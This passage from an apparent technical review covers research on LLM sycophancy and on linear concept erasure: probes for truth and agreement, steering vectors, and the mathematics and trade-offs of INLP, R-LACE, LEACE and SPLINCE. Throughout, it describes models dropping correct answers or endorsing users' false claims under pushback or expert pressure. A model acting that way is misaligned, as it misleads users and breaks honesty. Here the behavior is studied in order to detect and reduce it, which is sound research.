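If a model represented truth along one direction, a probe trained on ordinary facts should detect when the model gives a user an answer it would otherwise reject. Ying and colleagues tested this by training separate probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe classified its own kind almost perfectly and the other four well.

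For sycophancy, the researchers used science questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for models. They first recorded the model's answer without any pressure, then added a biography of an expert who preferred either that answer or a different one. In the first version the model repeated its answer, and in the second it switched to the expert's. Llama-3.3-70B switched only 8.5% of the time, so the researchers had to select the cases where it did. To separate the two versions, a probe has to detect that the model has abandoned its own answer, because the model agrees with the expert in both.

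Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the sycophancy dataset, barely above chance. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including sycophancy. So at least one direction works for both ordinary truth and sycophancy, but training a probe only on plain facts doesn't pick it out, because many other directions separate true from false factual statements equally well.

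In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements fitted this instruction, and Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. If it had learned only whether a statement fitted the instruction, it should have scored about 0.5. The much lower score means the ordinary truth signal was still there and the probe had partly learned it backwards.

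Format could explain part of the failure on sycophancy, since the plain facts are full sentences and the exam answers name a lettered option. But probes transferred better in base models, which have had no chat training, even though the formats were the same. Probes trained on facts reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.62 in the chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter chat model. In Qwen models, the same gap between base and chat versions appeared only with stronger regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small. With that reservation, chat training seems to move sycophantic answers away from ordinary falsehoods in the hidden states. This doesn't fit the simple idea that training on people's ratings merges truth and approval into one direction.

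Ying and colleagues then looked for directions that differ in how widely they apply. Their method, Stratified INLP, adapts an existing erasure algorithm. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this on what was left. The first five directions worked on all the datasets. The first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a test in which models lie about insider trading. After removing the widely shared directions, they did the same within each dataset. The new directions worked on the dataset they came from, but their accuracy was close to chance on the others.

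The researchers also used LEACE, another erasure method, to remove one kind of truth at a time, and then trained new probes. No probe could detect the erased kind, while probes for the remaining kinds still classified their own statements perfectly. But some of those probes now failed on other kinds of statement that they had handled before the erasure, so the erased directions must have been shared by some kinds of truth and not others. In a model of these overlaps fitted by Ying and colleagues, directions shared by three to six datasets had the most weight.

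This complicates editing because removing one direction that predicts sycophancy may leave several others in place. Checking that one truth probe still works also gives little evidence about how the edit affected other kinds of truth.

The general direction works most widely, but some narrower directions are better for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured how much Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer to a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one dataset raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07, so the odds changed by only 5–7%. The direction specific to sycophancy did worse than the general one. None of the questions included a user's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show which direction would best help a model resist pressure.

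### Agreement and truth, layer by layer

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement start out almost identical, separate by layer 25 and move partly back together after layer 30. Their classifier also had trouble telling the two apart in early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, where it mistook 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements for genuine ones but almost never confused agreement with disagreement. In late layers, it mistook only 749 sycophantic agreements for genuine ones.

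Two ordinary signals would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 when the model agrees with the user and −1 when it disagrees, and another is k when the user's claim is true and −k when it is false. Then the four possible cases are:

| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | (1, k) | (1, −k) |
| Model disagrees | (−1, k) | (−1, −k) |

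Vennemeyer and colleagues find each direction by the difference of means between one behavior and all the other cases. If the four cases are equally common, genuine agreement gets a direction proportional to (1, k) and sycophantic agreement one proportional to (1, −k). The cosine between them is

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

With k = 0.07 the cosine is 0.99, and with k = 0.93 it is 0.07. The reported cosines would therefore fit a model that represents agreement from the start and whose representation of the claim's truth grows in the middle layers until it is about as strong. This would help someone editing the representations, because agreement and truth would lie on separate axes.

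The steering results do not establish that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate mechanisms, because a single agreement axis could have given the same selective results. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the largest change in any other behavior averaged 1.0 point. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim in this test and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered forward along the sycophantic direction and backward along the genuine-agreement direction. Pushing the model toward agreement in general would also have raised sycophantic agreement alone, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and pushing it away from agreement would have lowered genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed at about zero.

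Their test on questions about common misconceptions avoids this problem, because both rates could rise or fall. The unsteered model endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of answers and correctly agreed with the user in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, the drops are 9% and 3%, so the effect is less selective than the point changes suggest. Adding the genuine direction raised correct agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The two kinds of agreement seem to respond differently, but the effects are much smaller than in the first test and the separation is less clear.

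The evidence that praise is represented separately from agreement is firmer. Projecting out the directions for sycophantic agreement reduced detection of that behavior to chance but left detection of praise intact. Removing the praise directions left both kinds of agreement detectable at every layer. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points on average and changed one of the other behaviors by as much as 7.9. Even so, an edit that stops a model from praising users excessively probably won't stop it from agreeing with their false claims.

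### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement may itself be more than one thing. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the assistant gives in after the user replies with pushback such as "No, that's not right". In opinion sycophancy, the assistant first challenges the user's strong opinion, then adopts it after similar pushback. The researchers trained probes and built steering vectors on each kind, then tested each on both kinds.

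| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, AUROC on factual / opinion cases | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, AUROC on opinion / factual cases | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Range of factual sycophancy when steered with the factual / opinion vector (percentage points) | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Range of opinion sycophancy when steered with the opinion / factual vector (percentage points) | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |
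| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, either vector controls both factual and opinion sycophancy, but in Llama each mostly controls its own kind. Applying the two vectors separately in Llama works somewhat better than applying a single combined vector. Baez and colleagues could reduce factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7% with separate vectors before too many replies became unclear, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector.

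The shared direction for factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma may partly reflect the wording of its replies. The researchers took hidden states from the end of each reply, after the model had already written something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." A direction for apologizing would transfer very well between the two kinds of sycophancy. A simple classifier using only the text of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinion cases, almost as high as the probes. In Llama, the same classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, leaving somewhat more for the probes to add.

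In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation, in which smaller Gemma and Llama models abandon a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. The direction they found overlapped little with the "truthful" directions from earlier work, which is consistent with truth and approval having separate directions. They could read the signal from Gemma's residual stream with 99.6% accuracy, but steering worked best in a few middle-layer attention heads that attend heavily to the user's expression of doubt. This is a reason to look for the approval signal in the attention heads, before it mixes with other information in the residual stream.

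### How far layer, token position and task explain the disagreement

Differences between models can't be the main reason for the conflicting results, because five of the studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Study | What the model was doing | Where the researchers read the hidden state | Finding in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Judging a statement or word in one word | Last token before the answer | Judgment and truth positions correlate at 0.741, and the axes have a similarity of 0.382 |
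| Poulis and colleagues | Reading a statement | Final period of the statement | Early truth probes reverse on negated statements |
| Ying and colleagues | Stating a fact or answering an exam question | Average over the answer's tokens | Truth probes reach only 0.59 on sycophancy |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Responding to a user's claim | End of the response | Two kinds of agreement start together and then separate |
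| Baez and colleagues | Responding to pushback | End of the response | Factual and opinion vectors have a cosine of −0.11 |

Token position probably explains a good deal. Just before a one-word verdict, the last token's hidden state has to contain everything that affects the answer. Questions about whether something is good and whether it is true are both answered with a favorable or an unfavorable word. Lu and colleagues would therefore probably find a common axis at this point even if the model had worked out valence and truth along separate directions. By the end of a response, the model has given its answer, and the hidden state can separately represent what the answer was and whether it was correct.

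The similarity between two directions can depend heavily on the token at which they are measured. In Llama-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues derived one direction from arithmetic problems and another from general factual claims. At the final token of the response, the two had a cosine of 0.68, and detection on the arithmetic problems had an AUROC of 0.97. Two tokens earlier, the cosine was −0.12 and the AUROC was 0.68. A researcher who looked only at the earlier token might have concluded that the directions for the two subjects were unrelated.

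The choice of layer explains some of the rest. Models represent agreement, or the match between a city and a country, in earlier layers than the truth of the whole claim. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes readable at later layers for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, so comparing two tasks at one fixed layer can catch them at different stages. Baez and colleagues took their Llama steering vectors from layer 10, where truth probes still reverse on negated statements, and a later layer might have given a different cosine. But layer can't explain everything, because Lu and colleagues found their common axis in the middle of the network, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement furthest apart.

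Truth directions also depend on the task. When Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether a statement was correct, the directions changed, and probes could transfer better to tasks that rely on recalling facts. All of Lu and colleagues' tasks ask for an assessment, whereas Ying and colleagues' plain facts follow a request to "tell me a fact".

The most likely explanation is that models have several partly separate signals about truth, valence and agreement, and combine them when giving a verdict. This is still an inference, because none of these studies varied truth, valence and the user's opinion independently in one model and tracked all three from the middle of the prompt to the answer.

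If the account is right, deleting the verdict axis is a mistake. Suppose a model's position on that axis is s = T + cA, where T is the contribution of truth, A is approval and c is the weight on approval. Setting s to zero removes both terms and leaves the model no basis for assent. An editor who sees only s also can't tell a disliked truth from a liked falsehood when both have the same value of s. But if A is also readable along another direction, the editor can subtract cA from s and recover T. To do this, the editor has to read approval along one direction and correct for it along another, which deleting a single direction can't do.

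## How null-space projection and least-squares erasure work

Researchers developed the main erasure methods between 2020 and 2023, mostly to remove gender from the vectors that represent words and short biographies. Each method uses a sample of hidden states labeled for the concept to produce a formula for editing new, unlabeled hidden states. For approval, the label A is again 1 for liked claims and 0 for disliked ones.

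The methods can treat truth very differently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is a verdict axis equal to T + A, where T is the claim's truth value and A is its approval. The second is A alone. The four combinations of true or false and liked or disliked are equally common. A good edit would remove A from both coordinates and leave T on the verdict axis.

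### Directional ablation

The simplest edit is directional ablation, h → h − (u·h)u, which removes each hidden state h's component along the unit vector u. Subtracting only half the component gives a weaker edit. Subtracting twice the component reverses its sign, which *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes as switching a concept to its opposite. The paper also shows how to make the edit permanent. The last step of an attention layer is a matrix multiplication, so a developer can multiply that matrix by I − uuᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the edited model will run as fast as the original.

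The result depends on the choice of u. In the example, ablating the verdict axis removes T but leaves A unchanged in the second coordinate, the reverse of what the editor wants. Ablating the second coordinate instead leaves approval in the verdict.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a probe choose the direction and then repeated the process. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works like this:

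1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which w·h = 0. For a two-valued concept, this is directional ablation with u = w/‖w‖.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states, project out its direction too, and continue until no new probe beats guessing the more common label.

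In practice, the researchers ran a fixed number of rounds. After 35 rounds on a standard set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while ten chosen by hand, from pairs such as "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. Defining approval by a few pairs like "good" and "bad" could similarly miss a lot.

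INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. In the two-coordinate example, the best probe for approval uses only the second coordinate, so the first round deletes that. But liked claims still score higher on average on the verdict axis, so a new probe can beat guessing. The second round therefore deletes the verdict axis too, which removes the information about truth along with the remaining information about approval.

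This happens because the best probe and the difference of means can point in different directions, as they did in the earlier example with correlated noise. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed projecting out the difference of means instead. Their method, mean projection, needed one projection to remove gender from the word vectors where INLP needed 10–15. (A few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group, which is the method's main weakness.)

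The extra projections can improve a model's score on other tests for reasons unrelated to erasure. INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so it did not come from removing gender. Anyone who sees a model improve on another test after many rounds of INLP should therefore check whether random projections produce the same gain before crediting the erasure.

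### Erasure as a game

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), erasure is a game between two players. One chooses a linear probe θ to make the prediction loss small. The other chooses a projection P, which can remove up to k dimensions, to make the same loss large:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(Aₙ, θ·Phₙ),

where ℓ is the loss on the n-th example. INLP plays only the probe's side properly. It finds the best probe and deletes that probe's direction, without asking which deletion would do most to hinder the next probe. For squared loss, the paper proves that the best direction to delete is the covariance between the hidden states and the label, while INLP begins with the weights of the best regression.

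Logistic loss has no such formula. The set of projections is also awkward to search, because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger, convex set of matrices. It alternates between updating the probe to lower its loss and updating the matrix to raise that loss, and after each round it moves the matrix back into the permitted set. The editor chooses k, which should be the smallest value that raises the loss to its maximum.

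One experiment tested R-LACE and INLP on biographies represented by BERT, an older language model. Before any edit, a linear probe identified the subject's gender 99.3% of the time, and another classifier identified the subject's profession 79.1% of the time. Removing one direction with R-LACE cut accuracy on gender to 52.5%, about what always guessing the same gender would achieve, and left accuracy on profession at 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to cut accuracy on gender to a similar level, and accuracy on profession fell to 71.9%.

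This also overturned a conclusion from the 2020 paper, which had taken the large number of INLP rounds as a sign that gender occupied dozens or hundreds of directions. The number of rounds is a poor guide to how many directions an editor has to remove. Likewise, some of the truth directions that Ying and colleagues found with their version of INLP may be remnants that earlier rounds failed to remove.

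### What linear guardedness requires

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit has to do to stop linear probes. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of liked claims, μ₀ the average for disliked ones, and p the share of claims that are liked. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- Linear guardedness: for every convex loss function, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
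- Equal means: μ₁ = μ₀.
- Zero covariance: Cov(h, A) = 0 in every coordinate.

The last two are equivalent because, for a two-valued label, Cov(h, A) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If both groups have the same mean hidden state, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean hidden state, so its average output is the same for both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss over each group is at least the loss at that average output. Guessing that output for every example therefore does at least as well as the probe.

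For the other direction, start a logistic probe at the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero and a predicted probability of p. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − A)h] = −Cov(h, A).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess. So if no probe can beat the constant guess, the covariance must be zero.

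An edit has the form r(h) = Mh + b, where M is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The edited states have covariance M·Cov(h, A) with the label A. The edit works when this covariance is zero, which happens exactly when Mδ = 0, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means. For a two-valued concept, ablating the single direction δ therefore satisfies the condition on any data. Ablating along a probe's weights, or along a first principal component such as Lu and colleagues' judgment axis, satisfies it only if that direction is parallel to δ.

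### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy Mδ = 0, including one that sets every hidden state to zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses the edit that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average of ‖r(h) − h‖².

Its formula follows from a short argument. Call the part that the edit subtracts e(h) = h − r(h). To leave no covariance with A, each coordinate of e must have the same covariance with A as the matching coordinate of h does. Among linear functions of h with a given covariance with A, the one that varies least is a multiple of the least-squares probe for A, because any other function includes variation that doesn't help to predict A. Every coordinate of e is therefore a multiple of the same probe score, and

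r(h) = h − t(h)δ, with t(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Here μ is the overall mean of the hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The score t(h) estimates how liked a claim is, on a scale where liked claims average exactly 1 more than disliked ones. (If the hidden states don't vary at all in some directions, a pseudoinverse takes the place of Σ⁻¹.)

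LEACE therefore measures approval along one direction, Σ⁻¹δ, and subtracts it along another, δ. A shared verdict axis requires these directions to differ. In the example, δ is (1, 1) and the score is A − ½, which depends only on the second coordinate. The table shows the hidden states after each method.

| | Liked truth | Disliked truth | Liked falsehood | Disliked falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
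| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Verdict axis ablated | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Mean projection and LEACE both remove approval and keep truth. But mean projection halves the effect of truth on the verdict axis and moves some of it into the second coordinate, where later layers might treat it as dislike. LEACE leaves the effect of truth unchanged. The example favors LEACE because truth and approval are independent and the second coordinate records approval without noise.

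Belrose and colleagues describe the same calculation in three steps. The first, whitening, multiplies the centered hidden states by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives them a variance of 1 in every direction and makes their components along perpendicular directions uncorrelated. The second step finds each whitened state's component along Wδ, and the third converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it from h. Without whitening, an orthogonal projection can delete information that the remaining coordinates could have restored. In the paper's example, the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent and each is 1 or −1, while the second coordinate is X₁ + Z. Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, for an average squared change of 2, whereas LEACE sets it to X₁, for an average squared change of 1.

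### When ablation is the same as LEACE

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE reduces to directional ablation along the difference of means, δ, when the hidden states have mean zero and their covariance matrix Σ is the identity. The covariance condition is stricter than necessary. It is enough that the component along δ is uncorrelated with every component orthogonal to δ, because Σ⁻¹δ then points in the same direction as δ.

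Real hidden states are far from white. Ying and colleagues found that they varied along only a small fraction of the available dimensions. Their mean usually isn't zero either, which plain ablation ignores. Suppose the component along δ averages 6 for liked claims and 4 for disliked ones. Ablation sets it to 0 for every claim, a value the later layers may never have received, while LEACE preserves the overall average of 5.

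Mean projection and LEACE give the same protection against linear probes, but only LEACE guarantees the smallest change to the representations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives mean projection too little credit by calling it a heuristic and LEACE the method with theoretical guarantees.

This difference can matter a lot in a language model. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, a method equivalent to mean projection for two-valued concepts. Guessing tokens from their overall frequency alone would give an error of 2.90. Removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect, so much of the damage under LEACE probably reflects the model's real use of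 parts of speech. The additional damage under SAL is a side effect of how it edits the representations.

LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can make a hidden state longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some models, the states grew from layer to layer until the output was meaningless. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection's matrix whenever the total variance would otherwise rise. Both matrices send δ to zero, so any blend of them does too.

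### Choices an editor has to make

An eraser removes whatever differs on average between the two labeled groups in the sample, so if the liked claims are also longer, it will remove some information about length. The labels also determine which approval signal the eraser targets, since a label for the user's stated opinion won't capture valence. If the labels are available while the model runs, an editor can use an exact version, which subtracts (A − p)δ and needs no probe score. That could work in an experiment where the researcher writes the user's opinion into the prompt, but ordinary conversations don't have labels.

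The difference of means, δ, is fairly easy to estimate, but the covariance matrix, Σ, is not, because it has about 8.4 million separate entries for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a least-squares probe can usually match every label in the sample, including the noise, which makes the eraser look better than it is. Lu and colleagues' 134 value statements would be far too few. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each concept and 50,000 general ones for the covariance matrix, which took under half an hour for a 14-billion-parameter model. Some approval survives if the estimate of δ is wrong. With a wrong Σ, the formula still removes the estimated δ but disturbs the hidden states more than necessary.

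Probes are a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although earlier work had found this information easiest to read in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues found that a stated opinion takes effect before the model retrieves an answer, so an eraser placed only after that point would probably come too late. To edit several layers, the editor has to fit the erasers in order, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through to the second layer, and fit the next eraser there.

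**Number of directions.** Erasing a label with two values requires removing one direction, and erasing a label with k values requires removing at most k − 1. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left probes above chance. Erasing separate two-valued labels for valence, the user's opinion and the expectation of reward would require removing at most three directions in total. Each extra direction removed risks losing useful information. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this risk by erasing one concept with LEACE and calculating what share of a probe's ability to predict another concept disappears. An editor could erase approval and measure the effect on truth in the same way before changing any of the model's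 answers.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers linear probes that minimize a convex loss on the data used to fit the eraser. As He and colleagues point out, a logistic probe trained on those data after LEACE outputs a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. That score shows only that the erasure was calculated correctly. On new claims, the two groups' means will differ slightly even if the claims come from the same source, and perhaps by a lot if the topic or wording changes.

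Even on the fitting data, a linear rule can sometimes distinguish two groups with equal means better than chance. Suppose that after an edit, liked claims score 1 on some direction two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise, while disliked claims score −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both groups average zero, so a logistic probe gains nothing from the score. But guessing "liked" whenever the score is positive is right two-thirds of the time. The edit therefore fails INLP's original definition of guardedness, which is based on accuracy, but meets LEACE's, which is based on convex losses.

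The guarantee also applies to all claims pooled together, and may not hold among true claims or false claims separately. In the earlier coin-flip model, liked and disliked claims already have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing. Task-conditional LEACE, from He and colleagues, instead equalizes the means within each truth value. Another variant, SPLINCE, equalizes them across all claims but preserves the hidden states' covariance with truth.

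The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes either. A small neural network still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85% accuracy after INLP and over 90% after R-LACE. Nonlinear erasers exist, but they tend to work only against the kind of probe they were fitted to.

The INLP and R-LACE papers warn that the output of a linear eraser is safe to pass only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network. When the edit is made in the middle of a language model, the output instead goes to attention and feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear. Attention can also copy information about approval back in from earlier tokens that the edit didn't touch.

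## What erasure costs when true claims are usually the approved ones

People probably endorse true claims more often than false ones, so in many samples the liked claims will be mostly true. The difference of means between liked and disliked claims then partly reflects the difference between true and false ones, so an eraser that uses only the approval labels also removes some information about truth. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained on one concept tends to use features that are merely correlated with it, so removing the features it uses can do more harm than good.

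### Why global and conditional erasure conflict

LEACE guarantees global guardedness, which means that no linear probe can predict approval across all claims pooled together. Independence given truth requires conditional guardedness, where no linear probe can predict approval among the true claims or among the false ones. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that if two binary labels are associated, no edit can provide both global and conditional guardedness for one label while keeping a linear signal for the other. Here the edit is meant to erase approval and retain truth.

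The proof is short. Take any linear score computed from the edited hidden states, such as the output of a truth probe, and suppose that conditional guardedness holds. True claims then have the same average score whether or not users like them. Call it g₁, and call the average for false claims g₀. If a share π_L of liked claims and a share π_D of disliked claims are true, the two groups' average scores are

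liked: g₀ + π_L(g₁ − g₀)

disliked: g₀ + π_D(g₁ − g₀)

and the difference between them is (π_L − π_D)(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since truth and approval are associated, π_L − π_D isn't zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates true claims from false ones on average.

A score that measures only truth will be higher on average for liked claims, because more of them are true. Global erasure removes this difference from every linear score, so one that still tracks truth will typically rate liked claims lower than disliked claims with the same truth value.

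A more powerful eraser with the same target has the same problem. He et al. also prove that if the edited states are fully independent of approval, no score computed from them, linear or not, can both track truth and be independent of approval given truth. This is the known conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to hidden states.

Their experiments used embeddings (vectors that represent whole inputs) of X-rays and face photographs, and did not test truth or approval. The proof applies to any pair of binary labels, so extending it to truth and approval is an inference from the mathematics.

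### A worked example

Let T be 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let A be 1 for a liked claim and −1 for a disliked one. Half the claims are true, half are liked, and T and A match 80% of the time. The hidden state has two coordinates,

x₁ = T + 0.5A + noise

x₂ = A + noise,

where the noise terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first coordinate is a verdict axis that mixes truth with approval, and the model assents when it is positive. The second records approval alone.

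Among liked claims, T averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so x₁ averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and x₂ averages 1. The averages for disliked claims are −1.1 and −1. A global eraser therefore has to remove the direction (1.1, 1), and the only linear score that survives, apart from its scale, is

x₁ − 1.1x₂ = T − 0.6A + noise.

The verdict axis contained only 0.5 units of approval, but the eraser subtracted 1.1. It removed the extra 0.6 because approved claims are more often true.

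If the fitting data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of claim, T averages zero among both liked and disliked claims. The direction to remove is then (0.5, 1), and the remaining score is x₁ − 0.5x₂ = T + noise. Comparing liked and disliked claims within each truth value gives the same result. The table shows how often the model assents when the threshold is kept at zero.

| | Before erasure | Global erasure | Balanced or within-truth erasure |
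|---|---|---|---|
| Liked truth | 99.9% | 70% | 96% |
| Disliked truth | 84% | 98% | 96% |
| Liked falsehood | 16% | 2% | 4% |
| Disliked falsehood | 0.1% | 30% | 4% |
| Accuracy when T and A match 80% of the time | 97% | 76% | 96% |
| Accuracy with all four kinds equally common | 92% | 84% | 96% |

Global erasure reverses the model's bias and makes it larger. Before erasure, the model favored liked claims. Afterward, it rejects 30% of liked truths and accepts 30% of disliked falsehoods. As with the "more reluctant" model earlier, a test containing only users' mistaken beliefs would not reveal the problem.

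The size of the reversed bias doesn't depend on how biased the model was at the start. Even if x₁ had been T plus noise, with no approval in it, global erasure would have left T − 0.6A, so an eraser fitted to unbalanced data can bias a verdict that was unbiased.

The error reverses direction if liked claims in the fitting data are mostly false. This could easily happen, because sycophancy datasets often consist mostly of questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. If T and A match only 20% of the time, the eraser leaves T + 0.6A, which gives approval more weight than the original verdict did, and assent to disliked truths falls from 84% to 79%.

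### The same pattern in real data

He and colleagues found a similar reversal in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label to keep was a collapsed lung, and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Before erasure, a linear probe detected collapsed lungs better in patients with a tube than in those without one, by 0.063 in AUROC. After LEACE, it detected them worse in patients with a tube, by 0.194. The probe's overall AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. The loss occurred even though the researchers had trained a new linear probe on the erased embeddings. A small neural network lost only 0.021, so most of the information was still there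 in nonlinear form. It isn't clear which result is the better guide to a language model, whose later layers are nonlinear but have not been retrained to read edited states.

An editor can estimate the loss to linear readers before erasing anything. A formula derived by He et al. uses only pre-erasure statistics to predict the part of the loss that comes from comparing images across the two groups. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, its predictions explained 92–96% of the variation in that part of the loss.

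LEACE also left conditional leakage. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 in the original embeddings. The usual check would have missed this because attacks without the diagnosis reached 0.804, which is below the 0.886 achievable by guessing from the diagnosis alone.

The leakage can be much larger, even for linear probes. Pont and Garth tested erasers on four datasets in which the retained label and the unwanted concept matched in 88–95% of the training examples. They scored leakage from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect prediction. In one dataset, they erased gender from biographies of surgeons and nurses. After LEACE, a single linear probe for gender scored below 10, but linear probes for gender trained separately on surgeons and on nurses scored 95, against 99 before erasure. In photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds,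 the score for predicting the background within each label fell only from 86 to 72. The other two datasets, of tweets and online comments, had scores of 38 and 33 after erasure.

Pont and Garth measured accuracy on the retained label in the worst of the four combinations of label and concept. LEACE lowered it from 57% to 14% for the birds and from 79% to 59% for the biographies, hardly changed it for the comments, and raised it from 39% to 50% for the tweets. Accuracy can rise if the original bias was larger than the reversed bias after erasure. The theorem guarantees conditional leakage when the edited representation keeps a linear signal for the label, but it does not guarantee lower accuracy in every group.

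Using the true approval labels while the model runs can make the leakage worse. In the worked example, this version of the eraser subtracts 1.1A from x₁ and A from x₂. The first coordinate becomes T − 0.6A with its original noise, so at a fixed truth value, approval is easier to detect from it than before. He and colleagues tested an eraser of this kind, proposed for medical images, on the X-rays. After erasure, a neural network's score for detecting the tube at a fixed diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited embeddings, depending on the image model.

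### Preserving the covariance with truth

SPLINCE is an attempt to stop erasure from damaging the retained label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's requirement that the edited states have no covariance with the erased concept, and add a second one. For truth and approval, the edit's matrix M has to satisfy

M · Cov(h, A) = 0 and M · Cov(h, T) = Cov(h, T).

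Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the hidden states least. No edit meets both conditions if the two covariances point in the same direction.

The second condition makes a large difference when the labels are strongly associated. One experiment erased gender while trying to keep whether a biography described a professor, and the two labels matched 90% of the time. LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the profession and mean projection preserved 0.1%, while SPLINCE preserves all of it by construction.

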